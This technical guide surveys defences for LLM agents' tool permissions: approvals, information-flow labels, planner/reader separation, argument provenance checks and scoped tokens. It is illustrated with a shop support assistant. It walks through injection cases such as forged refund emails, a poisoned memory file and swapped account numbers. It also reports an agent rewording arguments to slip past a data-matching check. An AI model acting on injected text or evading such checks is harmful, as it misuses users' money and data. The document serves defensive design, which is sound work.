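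The automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only six that it allowed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because automatic review lets customers run its agent for longer. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and might have paid more attention if they'd had something to lose. That could explain their low overall figure better than it explains the drop during a session.

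Practitioners describe themselves as more careful than this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which suggests that people save their attention for requests that seem dangerous.

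The easiest way to reduce fatigue is to ask less often. Running Claude Code in a sandbox, where it can do little damage, cut its requests for permission by 84%, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). This works only if the sandbox is set up correctly, and it doesn't protect against actions that take effect outside the sandbox, such as issuing a real refund.

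Another way is to combine decisions. Hempel and colleagues' own defence holds back doubtful actions while the agent continues the task as if they had happened. A reviewer, either a person or a model, then has more evidence for deciding whether to allow them. The method suits tasks with few doubtful actions. On AgentDyn, tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their usual completion rate under attack, while those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

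### Letting users write the rules

Users could also set permissions in advance, so that the agent rarely has to ask. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of emails, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond it.

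The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. People in the third group first set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

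| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Users write rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions. After statistical adjustment, their share was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed every action (95% interval, 8.1 to 32.1). It was 14.5 points lower than that of the group with a screening model, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed most of the necessary actions and felt about equally in control.

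Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most rules left the decision until the agent was about to act. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". "Never" would have blocked every excessive action in that category without blocking any necessary ones, though participants couldn't have known this when they wrote the rules.

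The study can't show why these participants approved so much. People who chose "never" saw no requests in that category, so those who did see requests may have been more permissive to begin with. That can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the rule-writing group personally approved 133 of all 245 excessive actions (54%), compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Writing a rule may have made people feel they had already been careful.

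The simulation had no real consequences, and its four broad categories limited how precise the rules could be. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, although the result was similar without them. The study is good evidence that "ask" can be weaker protection than it appears, but it doesn't show that more specific rules would fail. Yan suggests showing users examples of the actions that an "ask" rule would send back to them. For reversible actions, a short countdown could let users cancel without requiring a click each time.

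### Whether a person must always be involved

US officials disagreed about this at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026. MeriTalk (2026), a government technology news site, reports that Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer of Customs and Border Protection, wanted people to stay involved in everything agents do, saying "[the] human has always to be in the loop." The agency handles personal and law enforcement information that must not leave its networks.

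Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given staff cuts and limited contract support. Rojas would let agents with few privileges do the work and report back, under continuous monitoring. Rojas also said that an agent shouldn't inherit the access rights of the employee who uses it.

The approval data supports Rojas on routine steps. A person who has to approve everything soon stops noticing dangerous requests, so the agency pays for the person's time and gets little protection. But monitoring may reveal a mistake only after the agent has sent data or paid money, so Phogat's position is stronger for these irreversible actions. Anthropic also still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, even though it has made automatic review the default for most customers.

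Both positions depend on narrow permissions. If an agent can't do much harm without approval, the agency can safely ask a person less often, and that person has more time for each request.

### Approvals at the shop

The shop can apply narrowings automatically and sort expansions by what they would allow.

| What the assistant needs midway through a clerk's task | Who decides | How long the decision lasts |
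|---|---|---|
| `search_help`, or `read_order` for another order | The host allows it | The current task |
| `read_customer_record` for the open case | The host allows it | The current task |
| A refund that brings the total on an order to €50 or less | The clerk | One refund |
| A refund that brings the total to between €50 and €500 | The manager | One refund, within 30 minutes |
| An email to an outsider | The manager | One email |
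| `run_sql`, or a refund total over €500 | The host refuses | No approval is possible |

A clerk who explicitly asks for a €40 refund at the start has already made the decision in the third row, so the host shouldn't ask again. The host asks only when the assistant suggests a refund that the clerk hasn't mentioned.

To refund every order that arrived broken, the assistant should give the clerk one list instead of a separate request for each order. The host can add the order system's record of each parcel, such as whether it came back damaged. The clerk can then remove doubtful claims before any refunds go out. The clerk could check a list of twelve orders but would probably skim a list of two hundred.

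Nobody is available to approve new permissions during the nightly job, so the host refuses every expansion and leaves a note for the morning. A customer may have to wait a few hours for a refund, but text that the assistant reads overnight can't give it access to a new tool.

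## Limiting actions after the agent reads untrusted or confidential material

Even a valid request from the manager can lead the assistant to text written by an attacker. Suppose the manager asks it to refund every order that arrived broken, and one of the morning's emails, sent by an attacker, falsely says that order 5310 was crushed in the post. The rules described so far would allow that refund because it matches the request. The host has to track where content came from, as well as who made the request, to notice the problem.

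*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection from data injection. In a data injection, the attacker's text only supplies false information, without giving the agent orders. For example, a user asks an agent to find and follow a program's installation guide. The agent finds a guide on a fake project page, and the guide's commands install the attacker's software. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would have little to detect, because the user wanted installation commands.

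Attacks that look routine may also succeed more often than obvious ones. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested undefended agents on two sets of attacks. The agents carried out the attack in 12 of 46 runs when the text made it fairly obvious, and in 23 of 52 when the wording was routine and the attack lay in the structure of the files. The two sets used different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

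### Labels for trust and confidentiality

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and passes them on to whatever a program makes from that data. A trust label, which researchers usually call an integrity label, records whether an outsider could have influenced the data. A confidentiality label records who may read it. The two are independent, so data can be untrusted without being secret, like a public web page, or both secret and trusted, like the shop's accounts.

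| Material | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's request | Anyone | Yes |
| A help page | Anyone | Yes |
| Status and price of order 4127 | Staff and the customer who placed it | Yes |
| Status and price of order 4200 | Staff and a different customer | Yes |
| The email about order 4127 | Staff and its sender | No |

The first row follows *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), which treats the user's request as public and trusted by default. If the shop marked the request as staff-only, that label would block every reply to a customer.

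When an output depends on several inputs, it gets the strictest combination of their labels. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, write a label as a pair (R, t), where R is the set of permitted readers and t is the level of trust. Two labels combine as

(R₁, t₁) ∧ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

A reply based on order 4127 and the email about it is therefore untrusted, and staff and the customer may read it, provided the customer sent the email. If the assistant also reads order 4200, only staff may read what it writes next, because neither customer may see the other's order. This restriction stops the assistant from emailing details from one customer's record to another customer, which the shop's earlier rules did not prevent.

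A language model may draw on anything in its context, so the cautious approach is to give everything it writes the combined label of the whole context. Summarizing doesn't remove the label. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) applies the same rule to decisions. If the assistant refunds an order only because it read in an email that the item was broken, the refund depends on untrusted data even if the manager typed the order number and the amount.

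Costa and colleagues' system checks two conditions before a tool call. An action with consequences may go ahead only if its label is trusted, and data may go only to people its label allows. The second condition limits the harm from prompt injection, because even a hijacked agent can't send data to people who aren't allowed to read it, but it doesn't prevent the injection itself.

The host also has to work out what the agent's label would be after the call. Kravchenko and colleagues give the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step. Before the call, the agent has read nothing confidential, so a check on its current label would allow the email.

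### The shop's six tools after an email

Suppose the manager writes: "Deal with the new complaint about order 4127. Refund €40, reply to the customer, and find out how many other orders had the same fault." The request is broad enough to justify all six tools. The assistant then reads the complaint, which a stranger may have written.

| Tool | After the assistant reads the email | Reason |
|---|---|---|
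| `search_help` | Unaffected | It reads public pages |
| `read_order` | Unaffected | It changes nothing, and the manager may see every order |
| `read_customer_record` | Unaffected | The same applies to customer records |
| `issue_refund` | Only order 4127 and €40 | Both values are in the manager's request |
| `send_email` | Only to the customer who placed order 4127 | The manager named the order, and the shop's records give the address |
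| `run_sql` | Withdrawn | The whole command could come from the email |

The reply has to answer the complaint, so its text may draw on it. The email could still persuade the assistant to open another customer's record. The manager may see that record, but its confidentiality label would then stop the assistant from writing to the customer who complained, so the attack would waste time without leaking anything.

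To count the other faulty orders, the manager can open a new conversation that doesn't contain the email, where `run_sql` is still available with the usual confirmation.

Intent certificates, which limit a task's arguments from the start, would impose some of the same restrictions. Labels add these restrictions only when outside text arrives, so a manager working with the shop's own data keeps all the tools.

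### Removing tools once untrusted text enters

The simplest design treats the whole conversation as contaminated after the first untrusted read. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a version in which the agent may still summarize, classify and extract information, but high-risk actions fail or need approval. The restriction lasts until the context is reset or a procedure outside the model lifts it.

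Costa and colleagues tested how label checks affect attacks and ordinary tasks on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The attacker knew which tools the agent had and planted instructions for using them. Without any checks, 152 attacks succeeded. With label checks, none succeeded once the researchers excluded cases that AgentDojo had misjudged. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when there was no attack. The last column shows the results for Fides, the researchers' own system.

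| Setting | No label checks | Label checks | Fides with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel agency | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Bank | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped the ordinary agent from completing about half of its office tasks and most of its banking and Slack tasks. Travel was the exception because its policy let many tools run after the agent read untrusted material, as long as no confidential data leaked.

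This design suits requests in which the agent can take the consequential action before it reads untrusted or confidential material. The assistant can refund €40 on order 4127 before it opens the complaint, because the manager has already supplied the amount and order number. But it has to read the complaint to write a useful reply.

### Separating planning from reading

Another design keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tools. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes Willison's version, the dual-LLM pattern. A quarantined model with no tool access reads the untrusted data. The privileged model, which can call tools, never sees that data and refers to it only by a variable name.

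Costa and colleagues use the example of summarizing three emails and sending the summary to a colleague on Slack:

1. The planner calls the email tool, and the system stores the results in a variable.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarize that variable, and the system stores the summary in another.
3. The planner sends the second variable to the colleague the user named.

An instruction hidden in an email could spoil the summary, but it couldn't change the recipient or add a step.

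CaMeL, a 2025 system, builds on this pattern. As Girrens and Wang explain, its privileged model translates the user's request into code, which an interpreter runs. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and the interpreter checks that record against the tool's policy at every call. An email tool's policy, for example, could require that the recipient come from a trusted source. These checks are more flexible than a two-level trust label, but someone must write a correct policy for every tool.

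Fides, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, hides less from the planner. It puts a tool's result into a variable only if showing it would make the label on the planner's context more restrictive, so the planner still receives trusted data directly. When the next step depends on hidden text, the planner can query the quarantined model and restrict the answer, for instance to "true" or "false" for whether any email requests a meeting. A policy may then allow the planner to create a calendar event, because a true-or-false answer has little room for an injected instruction.

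With label checks on, Fides completed about 8 percentage points more AgentDojo tasks on average than the ordinary agent, and again no attack succeeded. The gap rose to 16 points with o1, a stronger reasoning model that handled the variables better. The policy is meant to block many of the tasks that still failed. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

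The more recent SPA, by Girrens and Wang, shows that label checks can prevent an agent from completing many ordinary tasks. Its planner writes the complete plan before any tool runs, and a checker then follows the labels through the plan. They tested it with GPT-5.4-nano on 97 AgentDojo tasks and 949 attacks. Without the label checks, 0.4% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 53% of ordinary tasks. Adding the checks cut attack success to zero but reduced completed tasks to 29%. In about half of the runs, the checker rejected the plan, usually because it passed outside data to a tool that required trusted input.

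The checks stopped only four more attacks and reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. These figures may understate the checks' benefit, because AgentDojo's attacks mostly rely on injected instructions, which a fixed plan already defeats. Girrens and Wang describe an attack that a fixed plan doesn't stop. On Monday, a user asks the agent to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay the invoice. The plan is correct, but the money goes to the attacker. SPA guards against this by storing the label with the saved data, so the account number is still marked untrusted on Tuesday.

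### Checking where each argument came from

The third design lets the agent read untrusted text and keep its tools, but checks the source of each argument that matters. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, have a separate model turn the user's request into a list of permitted calls before the agent reads anything. Each argument gets one of three rules:

- It must match a value in the user's request or in a trusted record.
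- It must come from a specified field in the result of a specified tool, called in the same session.
- The agent may choose it freely.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, and a message from an attacker then gives another account number. The agent proposes a payment with the right tool and amount but the attacker's account number. An ordinary program checks the call against a list of allowed calls and blocks it because the account isn't the one in the bill. The list also limits how many times a call can run and at what stage of the task. If the list doesn't cover a call, an isolated model reviews the call and may add it, which helps with steps that nobody foresaw.

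Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with CaMeL and other defences on four benchmarks. AgentDojo plants attacks in tool results, MCPTox in tool descriptions, and ASB in tool results and stored memory. AgentLAB spreads each attack over several records, so the harmful step looks like a normal part of a long task. These are the results with the model Qwen3-max:

| Benchmark | Attack success: no defence | CaMeL | ToolFence | Ordinary tasks completed: no defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
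|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 66.3% | 43.1% | 64.3% |
| ASB | 40.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 45.3% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox | 38.1% | 12.3% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 44.4% | 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | 76.3% | 35.2% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 40.1% | 61.1% |

ToolFence matched or beat CaMeL on security and completed far more tasks. On a sample of AgentDojo cases, it took 1.6 times as long as an undefended agent, while CaMeL took 13 times as long. However, the researchers who ran the comparison also designed ToolFence. The AgentDojo attacks followed six fixed templates, so an attacker who knew ToolFence's rules might do better.

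A simpler defence, which removes unneeded tools at the start, reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 1.5% but was noticeably weaker against attacks that kept the right tool and changed an argument. When Li and colleagues turned off ToolFence's argument checks in a separate test on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Turning off the reviewer barely affected security but cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%.

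ToolFence still failed against 29.4% of the AgentLAB attacks. Some of these attacks planted false options that looked like legitimate next steps, and others made a harmful action look so necessary that the reviewer approved it. Checking where a value came from also can't help if the user has passed on the attacker's value. In one banking task, the user's request gave the attacker's account as the new landlord's.

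AGATE, the system built by Zhang and colleagues, checks separately whether an action was authorized and where its data came from. Authorization can come only from the operator's settings or from an approval event that the host recorded. An approval covers one exact set of arguments and by default can be used three times within 30 minutes, although a refund approval should work only once. To trace data, AGATE stores short fragments of what the agent reads and searches for them in outgoing calls.

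One of its test cases closely resembles the shop example. An agent has to process two refunds if it finds a standing authorization, and otherwise ask for confirmation. An attacker has written in the agent's memory file that the user approved such refunds indefinitely. When the operator's settings didn't allow the refund tool, AGATE blocked the call, because a sentence in a file isn't an approval event. If the settings had allowed the tool, only the data check could have blocked the call.

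The data check is easier to evade. In another case, a forged approval led the agent to try to delete emails permanently. AGATE blocked the call because it contained text from an untrusted source. The agent then rewrote the arguments so that they no longer matched the untrusted text, and a later deletion call went through. Matching also blocks legitimate work, since copying text from one file to another is a normal task. Six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios included at least one refusal.

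Zhang and colleagues don't report a controlled attack success rate for AGATE or the share of tasks that failed because of its refusals, so nobody can yet rank it against ToolFence or CaMeL. Labeling everything a model writes after an untrusted read catches reworded text but blocks a lot of legitimate work. Matching copied text blocks less, but as the bypass illustrates, a model can defeat it by paraphrasing.

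### Evidence and authority

Both trusted and untrusted text can often give an agent useful information without having the authority to approve its actions. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that a user has permitted to send a report to a partner organisation's contact. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice and lists her address, which the assistant can use because the user has already approved sending the report to the contact. A document the assistant has retrieved contains a request to copy in Bob. That would be a new disclosure, so only someone entitled to approve it can add him.

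A source can be reliable without having authority. The shop's order system is good evidence that parcel 4127 came back damaged, but it has no authority to commit the shop to paying. The manager has that authority, but the manager's word is weak evidence about a parcel they have never seen. A trust label with only two levels would mark both sources as trusted and miss this difference.

The distinction also shows a weakness in the restricted answers that Fides uses. Zhou and Zhang imagine a system that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". The answer is too short to contain an injected instruction, but a "yes" can still lead the system to release confidential data. The system therefore has to check that the source is entitled to answer the question.

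Users can approve in advance the kinds of actions that instructions in a document may trigger. The manager could tell the assistant to carry out the tasks in a particular list, but only if they involve reading orders or replying to the customers who placed them. A refund request in the list would then have no effect.

### Exceptions to the labels

Some legitimate tasks require actions that the label rules forbid. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two established exceptions. Declassification allows a specified release of confidential data, and endorsement allows selected untrusted data to count as trusted for a particular purpose. The model must not be able to grant either, because any text that misleads it could also cause it to make an exception.

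Narrow exceptions are safer than resetting the label. In APPA, a person or program with the right authority can approve one exact call without changing the label. If the manager approves a reply that mentions a second customer's order, the next such reply needs its own approval. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that an agent can't clear this kind of block by reading more, since new material can only tighten the label.

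An agent can sometimes avoid the problem by having a separate reader handle the untrusted text. APPA can start a temporary copy of the agent, which reads the text and returns an answer from a fixed set, while the original keeps its label. In a similar example from *L3M* (2026), a reader with no permissions studies a bug report and replies with one of three words. Each reply gives the report's author at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the main agent. The author can still cause the reader to return the wrong word, and the protection disappears if the main agent opens the report itself.

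APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks in its tests, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. Some of those tests used business tasks that the researchers wrote themselves.

### Wrong labels

All these guarantees depend on correct labels. An order from the shop's own system may include delivery instructions that the customer typed. If the host labels the whole order as trusted, an attacker can put an injection in those instructions and avoid the email checks. The host should label each field separately and treat anything a customer can edit as untrusted.

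Labelling may be harder in practice than test results suggest. Costa and colleagues labelled a field in AgentDojo's data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a company deploying an agent doesn't have a list of the places where attackers will write.

Labelling everything as untrusted is safe but makes the agent useless. When a tool has no labels, APPA marks its result as unknown and lets the agent continue. If a later call depends on the missing label, the call fails unless an approved program supplies one. The shop could start this way and first label the fields that cause the most refusals.

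### When nearly everything is untrusted

Even correct labels accumulate as an agent reads, which researchers call label creep. After enough reading, most of the information in its context is untrusted or confidential, and the agent can use few tools.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied how far the arrangement of several agents can reduce the share of tool calls labelled sensitive. They simulated tasks of up to 20 tool calls divided among agents, without using a language model. Once an agent handled sensitive data, it kept the sensitive label, as did any agent it passed data to.

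Direct links between agents reduced the spread of labels because data didn't pass through agents that had no use for it. With four sensitive calls out of 20, sending everything through a central coordinator added about 5 percentage points to the share of labelled calls. Labels also spread less when there were more agents and when only a few of them had the sensitive tools. But labels still spread under the best arrangement, and the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. The simulation doesn't show how many tasks would fail, because a labelled call isn't necessarily blocked, but it suggests that splitting work among agents won't remove the need for exceptions.

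A support assistant is especially exposed to label creep because customers write most of what it reads. The shop should start each case in a new context so that one hostile email can't restrict the rest of the day's work. A blanket ban on tools after an untrusted read would stop the assistant from answering any email, so it is better to check where each recipient, order number and amount came from.

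The manager's request to refund every broken order needs one more step, because its order numbers come from the emails. The host can handle it like this:

1. A reader model with no tools sees one email at a time and answers "broken", "not broken" or "unclear".
2. The host identifies the customer from the sender's address, which the mail server has to authenticate, and looks up that customer's recent order. If there are several, it leaves the choice to the manager.
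3. The host takes the price and delivery record from the order system and adds the order to the list that the manager checks before any refunds go out.

An email can no longer name someone else's order, set an amount or add a recipient. The attacker can still lie about order 5310 if that order is theirs. The reader will probably answer "broken", and the manager will have to judge the claim against a delivery record that shows no damage.

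## Choosing where the rules are enforced

The host makes most of the checks described so far. These checks do little good if a call can reach the payment service by another route, or if the host sends a refund after the manager has withdrawn approval for it. The shop therefore has to decide where and when to enforce each rule.

### Six places to stop a call

| Place | Information it has | What can get around it | Cost |
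|---|---|---|---|
| The tool list shown to the model | The requester and the task, but no call yet | A call that names a hidden tool, or another tool with the same effect | Almost none, though changing the list can undo prompt caching |
| The agent's own program (the host) | The request, the arguments and where they came from | Anything that runs outside the host, such as a script the agent starts | Little delay, but the code may work with only one framework |
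| A gateway in front of the tools | The tool, the arguments and the contents of the caller's token | A direct connection to a tool | Some delay, and another system to run |
| The service that issues credentials | Who wants access, and to what | Misuse of an overly broad credential until it expires | An extra request for each new credential |
| The target service | The real order or account and its current state | Another account with more rights | Changes to the service, which its owner may refuse to make |
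| The operating system | Files, programs and network connections | Harmful use of a connection it allows | Setup work, and some blocked legitimate tasks |

Surapani and colleagues compare a similar set of places and find that a check near the model has more information about the task, while a check near the target service is harder to bypass. In their example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to email the user's salary details to an outside address, and the model proposes doing so.

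A check in the host can refuse the email because the user asked only for a summary and the address came from an invitation. A check built into the email tool has the address but no record of the invitation, so it can't tell this email from one the user wanted. A gateway receives a valid token and an outside recipient, so it must either refuse all outside emails or allow this one. But if a sub-agent contacts the email service without going through the host, only a check at the service can stop it.

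Some designs duplicate checks for this reason. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes one for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Its gateway can use details of the session to refuse a call early. Kubernetes then applies overlapping rules that the agent can't avoid.

Network controls are another useful second layer. *The Agent Access Model*, written by Silverlock and published by the network company Cloudflare, recommends them alongside checks in the host. The host can distinguish reading a record from changing it. Network rules can usually check only a connection's destination, but they also cover any programs the agent starts. With both in place, an attacker who exploits a bug in the host would still have few places to send data.

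Mellafe Zuvic describes running the same check inside the application, in a separate program beside it, or in a central gateway. The protection is equally strong in each case, as long as every call passes through the check and the model can't influence the policy.

The check must also refuse anything it can't interpret. An early version of Mellafe Zuvic's program refused payments above a ceiling but accepted the special value "not a number", because comparing it with any ceiling gives "false". The corrected version accepts only a finite number within the allowed range.

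Enforcing rules in the operating system matters most when an agent has a shell. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined which of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project, coding agents could bring about in different modes. The agent OpenCode's Plan mode blocks ordinary file editing but keeps the shell, so it could bring about the same 537 outcomes as the normal Build mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell and could bring about only 76, compared with 552 in the agent's other modes.

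The shop's assistant has no shell, so the operating system needs only simple rules. It should let the host connect only to the model provider and the gateway.

### Why hiding a tool isn't enough

Hiding a tool works better than instructing the model not to use it. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) gave three small models 200 tasks designed to tempt them into using unauthorized tools. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer messaged an analytics agent to demand an urgent refund. The table shows how often each model chose an unauthorized tool.

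| Model | All tools visible | All tools visible, with a list of the permitted ones | Unauthorized tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since the models could choose only from the tools they were shown. The other figures probably overstate the danger, because the test forced the models to call a tool even when refusing would have been right. Uppala also ran a test in which the models could decline, using 100 requests that the permitted tools couldn't satisfy. When only the written list restricted them, Claude Haiku 4.5 called a tool in 1% of cases and Llama in 87%.

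A shorter list also saves money, because the host sends the description of every visible tool with each request. Okta's *Fewer tools, fewer tokens* (2026) estimates that matching the list to the user's permissions can remove more than 90% of the tools in some cases and cut the cost of sending tool descriptions by about as much. Okta sells this feature and based the estimate on its own modelling.

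However, a hidden tool still exists, and a model can try to call it after reading its name in a hostile email. OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* describes a server that lets agents manage Kubernetes. The server had three settings for restricting its tools, including one meant to allow only read-only tools. The settings shortened the tool list, but before version 3.6.0 the server didn't check calls against them, so a client could run any tool by name. The entry rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10.

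Uppala's gateway avoids this by checking permissions twice, once when it builds the list and again when a call arrives. Building the list took a median of 1.5 milliseconds on a single machine, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer. Only the second check can apply to a call's arguments.

### How a correct policy gets lost

Every component can do its job correctly and the system can still allow something the policy forbids. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an assistant send one summary to Alice. The written policy correctly records the summary and the recipient. The system then issues the assistant a credential, but the credential can express only a general permission to send mail. The mail service confirms that the credential is genuine and would accept any message to anyone, including a message sending the full records to Bob.

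The credential doesn't contain the missing limits, so checking it more carefully wouldn't help. Either the mail service has to receive the limits some other way, or another component has to apply them before the message reaches the service.

Zhou and Zhang's general condition for avoiding this problem is that the credentials and checks together must allow only effects that the approved policy allows. To test it, the shop would list everything the assistant could do, describe each effect in the policy's terms, and look for any that the policy forbids. An implementation that allows less than the policy is safe but may block useful work. If the policy limits a total or requires a certain order of events, the comparison has to cover whole sequences of calls.

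The shop's payment key fails this test on its own, because it can refund any amount on any order. It passes when combined with the host's checks, but only if no other program has the key. If a developer copied the key into a reporting script, the combination would fail too, even though the rules hadn't changed.

A change to a tool can cause policy violations even if the tool's name and arguments stay the same. For example, the supplier of `send_email` might start sending a copy of each message to an analytics company, so every email would disclose customer data to an outsider. Zhou and Zhang suggest describing what data each tool may send, who may receive it and what the tool may change, so that a program can compare these effects with the policy. The program would miss any effects that the description left out.

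### Putting the limits in the credential

A more detailed credential can carry some of the limits that a general one leaves out. For example, Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension defined in the IETF standard *RFC 9396* (2023), can add a payment's amount and recipient to an OAuth request. Under this standard, the server that issues the token and the payment service enforce the limits together, so the limits work only if the payment service understands the extra details.

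OAuth token exchange, another published standard, lets a program swap one token for another. *Token Exchange for AI Agents*, a guide from the identity-software company WSO2, explains how an agent can use it to act for a signed-in user. The new token names the user in a field called `sub` and the agent in one called `act`, so the target service can identify both. At the shop, the order system could then apply a clerk's own limits even though the call came from the assistant.

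The exchange can produce a token that works for fewer services or operations, but it doesn't have to. According to Silverlock, the issuing server's policy determines what the new token allows. The token can also list earlier agents in a chain, which helps investigators trace an action.

Anyone who steals an ordinary token can use it until it expires. A standard called DPoP prevents this by tying the token to a secret key and requiring proof with each request that the sender holds that key. The proof covers the request's web address and its type, such as reading or writing, but not its contents, so a bug that changed a €40 refund to €400 after the host's check wouldn't invalidate it. Silverlock therefore recommends that the host finalize the complete request before checking it, and then send exactly that request.

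These standards don't yet form a complete system. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common way to record who is acting for whom, because existing specifications do this inconsistently. It was still an individual draft in April 2026. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol lets a server ask for a broader token when a call needs one, but Surapani and colleagues note that the protocol covers only the connection between one client and one server. It has no method for narrowing permissions as one agent passes work to another.

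### AgentCap's delegated tokens

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that issues a separate token for each approved tool call. Each token names the agent, session, action, resource and stated purpose, and has an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. In the paper's policy for a bank, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once.

A program checks seven conditions before it issues a token. These include that the agent has completed any required earlier steps, that the token would not complete a forbidden combination of permissions, and that a trusted source supports sensitive arguments such as a payee. A gateway checks the token again before running the call. The model fills in the purpose field itself, so the field shows only that the policy allows that purpose, not that the user intended it.

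An agent can pass some of its authority to a sub-agent by creating a child token. Let b be the number of calls a token allows, e its expiry time and d the number of further times an agent may delegate it. A child token, marked with a prime, must have the same action and resource as its parent and satisfy

b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Suppose the clerks' agent has a token for two lookups of order 4127, valid until 10:05, which it may delegate twice more. It can give a sub-agent a token for one lookup until 10:02, but not one for order 5310 or one that lasts until 10:10. The number of further delegations allowed, d, falls at every step, so the chain must end. The gateway checks every token in the chain back to the original, so revoking a token also invalidates all tokens delegated from it.

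Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another prompt injection benchmark.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
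| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Each result comes from a single run. The researchers wrote AgentCap's policies for AgentDojo by hand after reading the benchmark's tools and user tasks, and didn't change them once testing began. This is a fair way to test enforcement, but a real company can't read its users' requests in advance. This method also gave AgentCap an advantage over Progent, which had a model write its policies during each run and completed fewer tasks in the same test.

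The checks before a token is issued probably provide most of the protection, since a short-lived token for the wrong payee is still harmful. Some of the remaining attacks succeeded because the policy left an argument unprotected or a field unlabelled. Others targeted only the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't protect. The delay is not an obstacle, because each step took less than 0.2 milliseconds.

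AgentCap also lowers an agent's trust score after each refused call. With the default settings, three refusals in a row lower the score from 0.8 to 0.27 and suspend the agent. This stops an agent that keeps probing for gaps, but an attacker could presumably use it to shut down the shop's assistant by planting text that provokes three refusals.

### Service, transaction and user limits

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* advises companies to divide an agent's limits among three identities. The service identity is the account the agent's software runs under, the transaction identity applies to a single call, and the user identity belongs to the person the agent is working for.

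| Identity | Limits it should carry, according to AWS | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Broad limits on what the agent can ever do | The assistant can never reach the payroll system |
| Transaction | Limits on one operation | This call may refund €40 on order 4127 |
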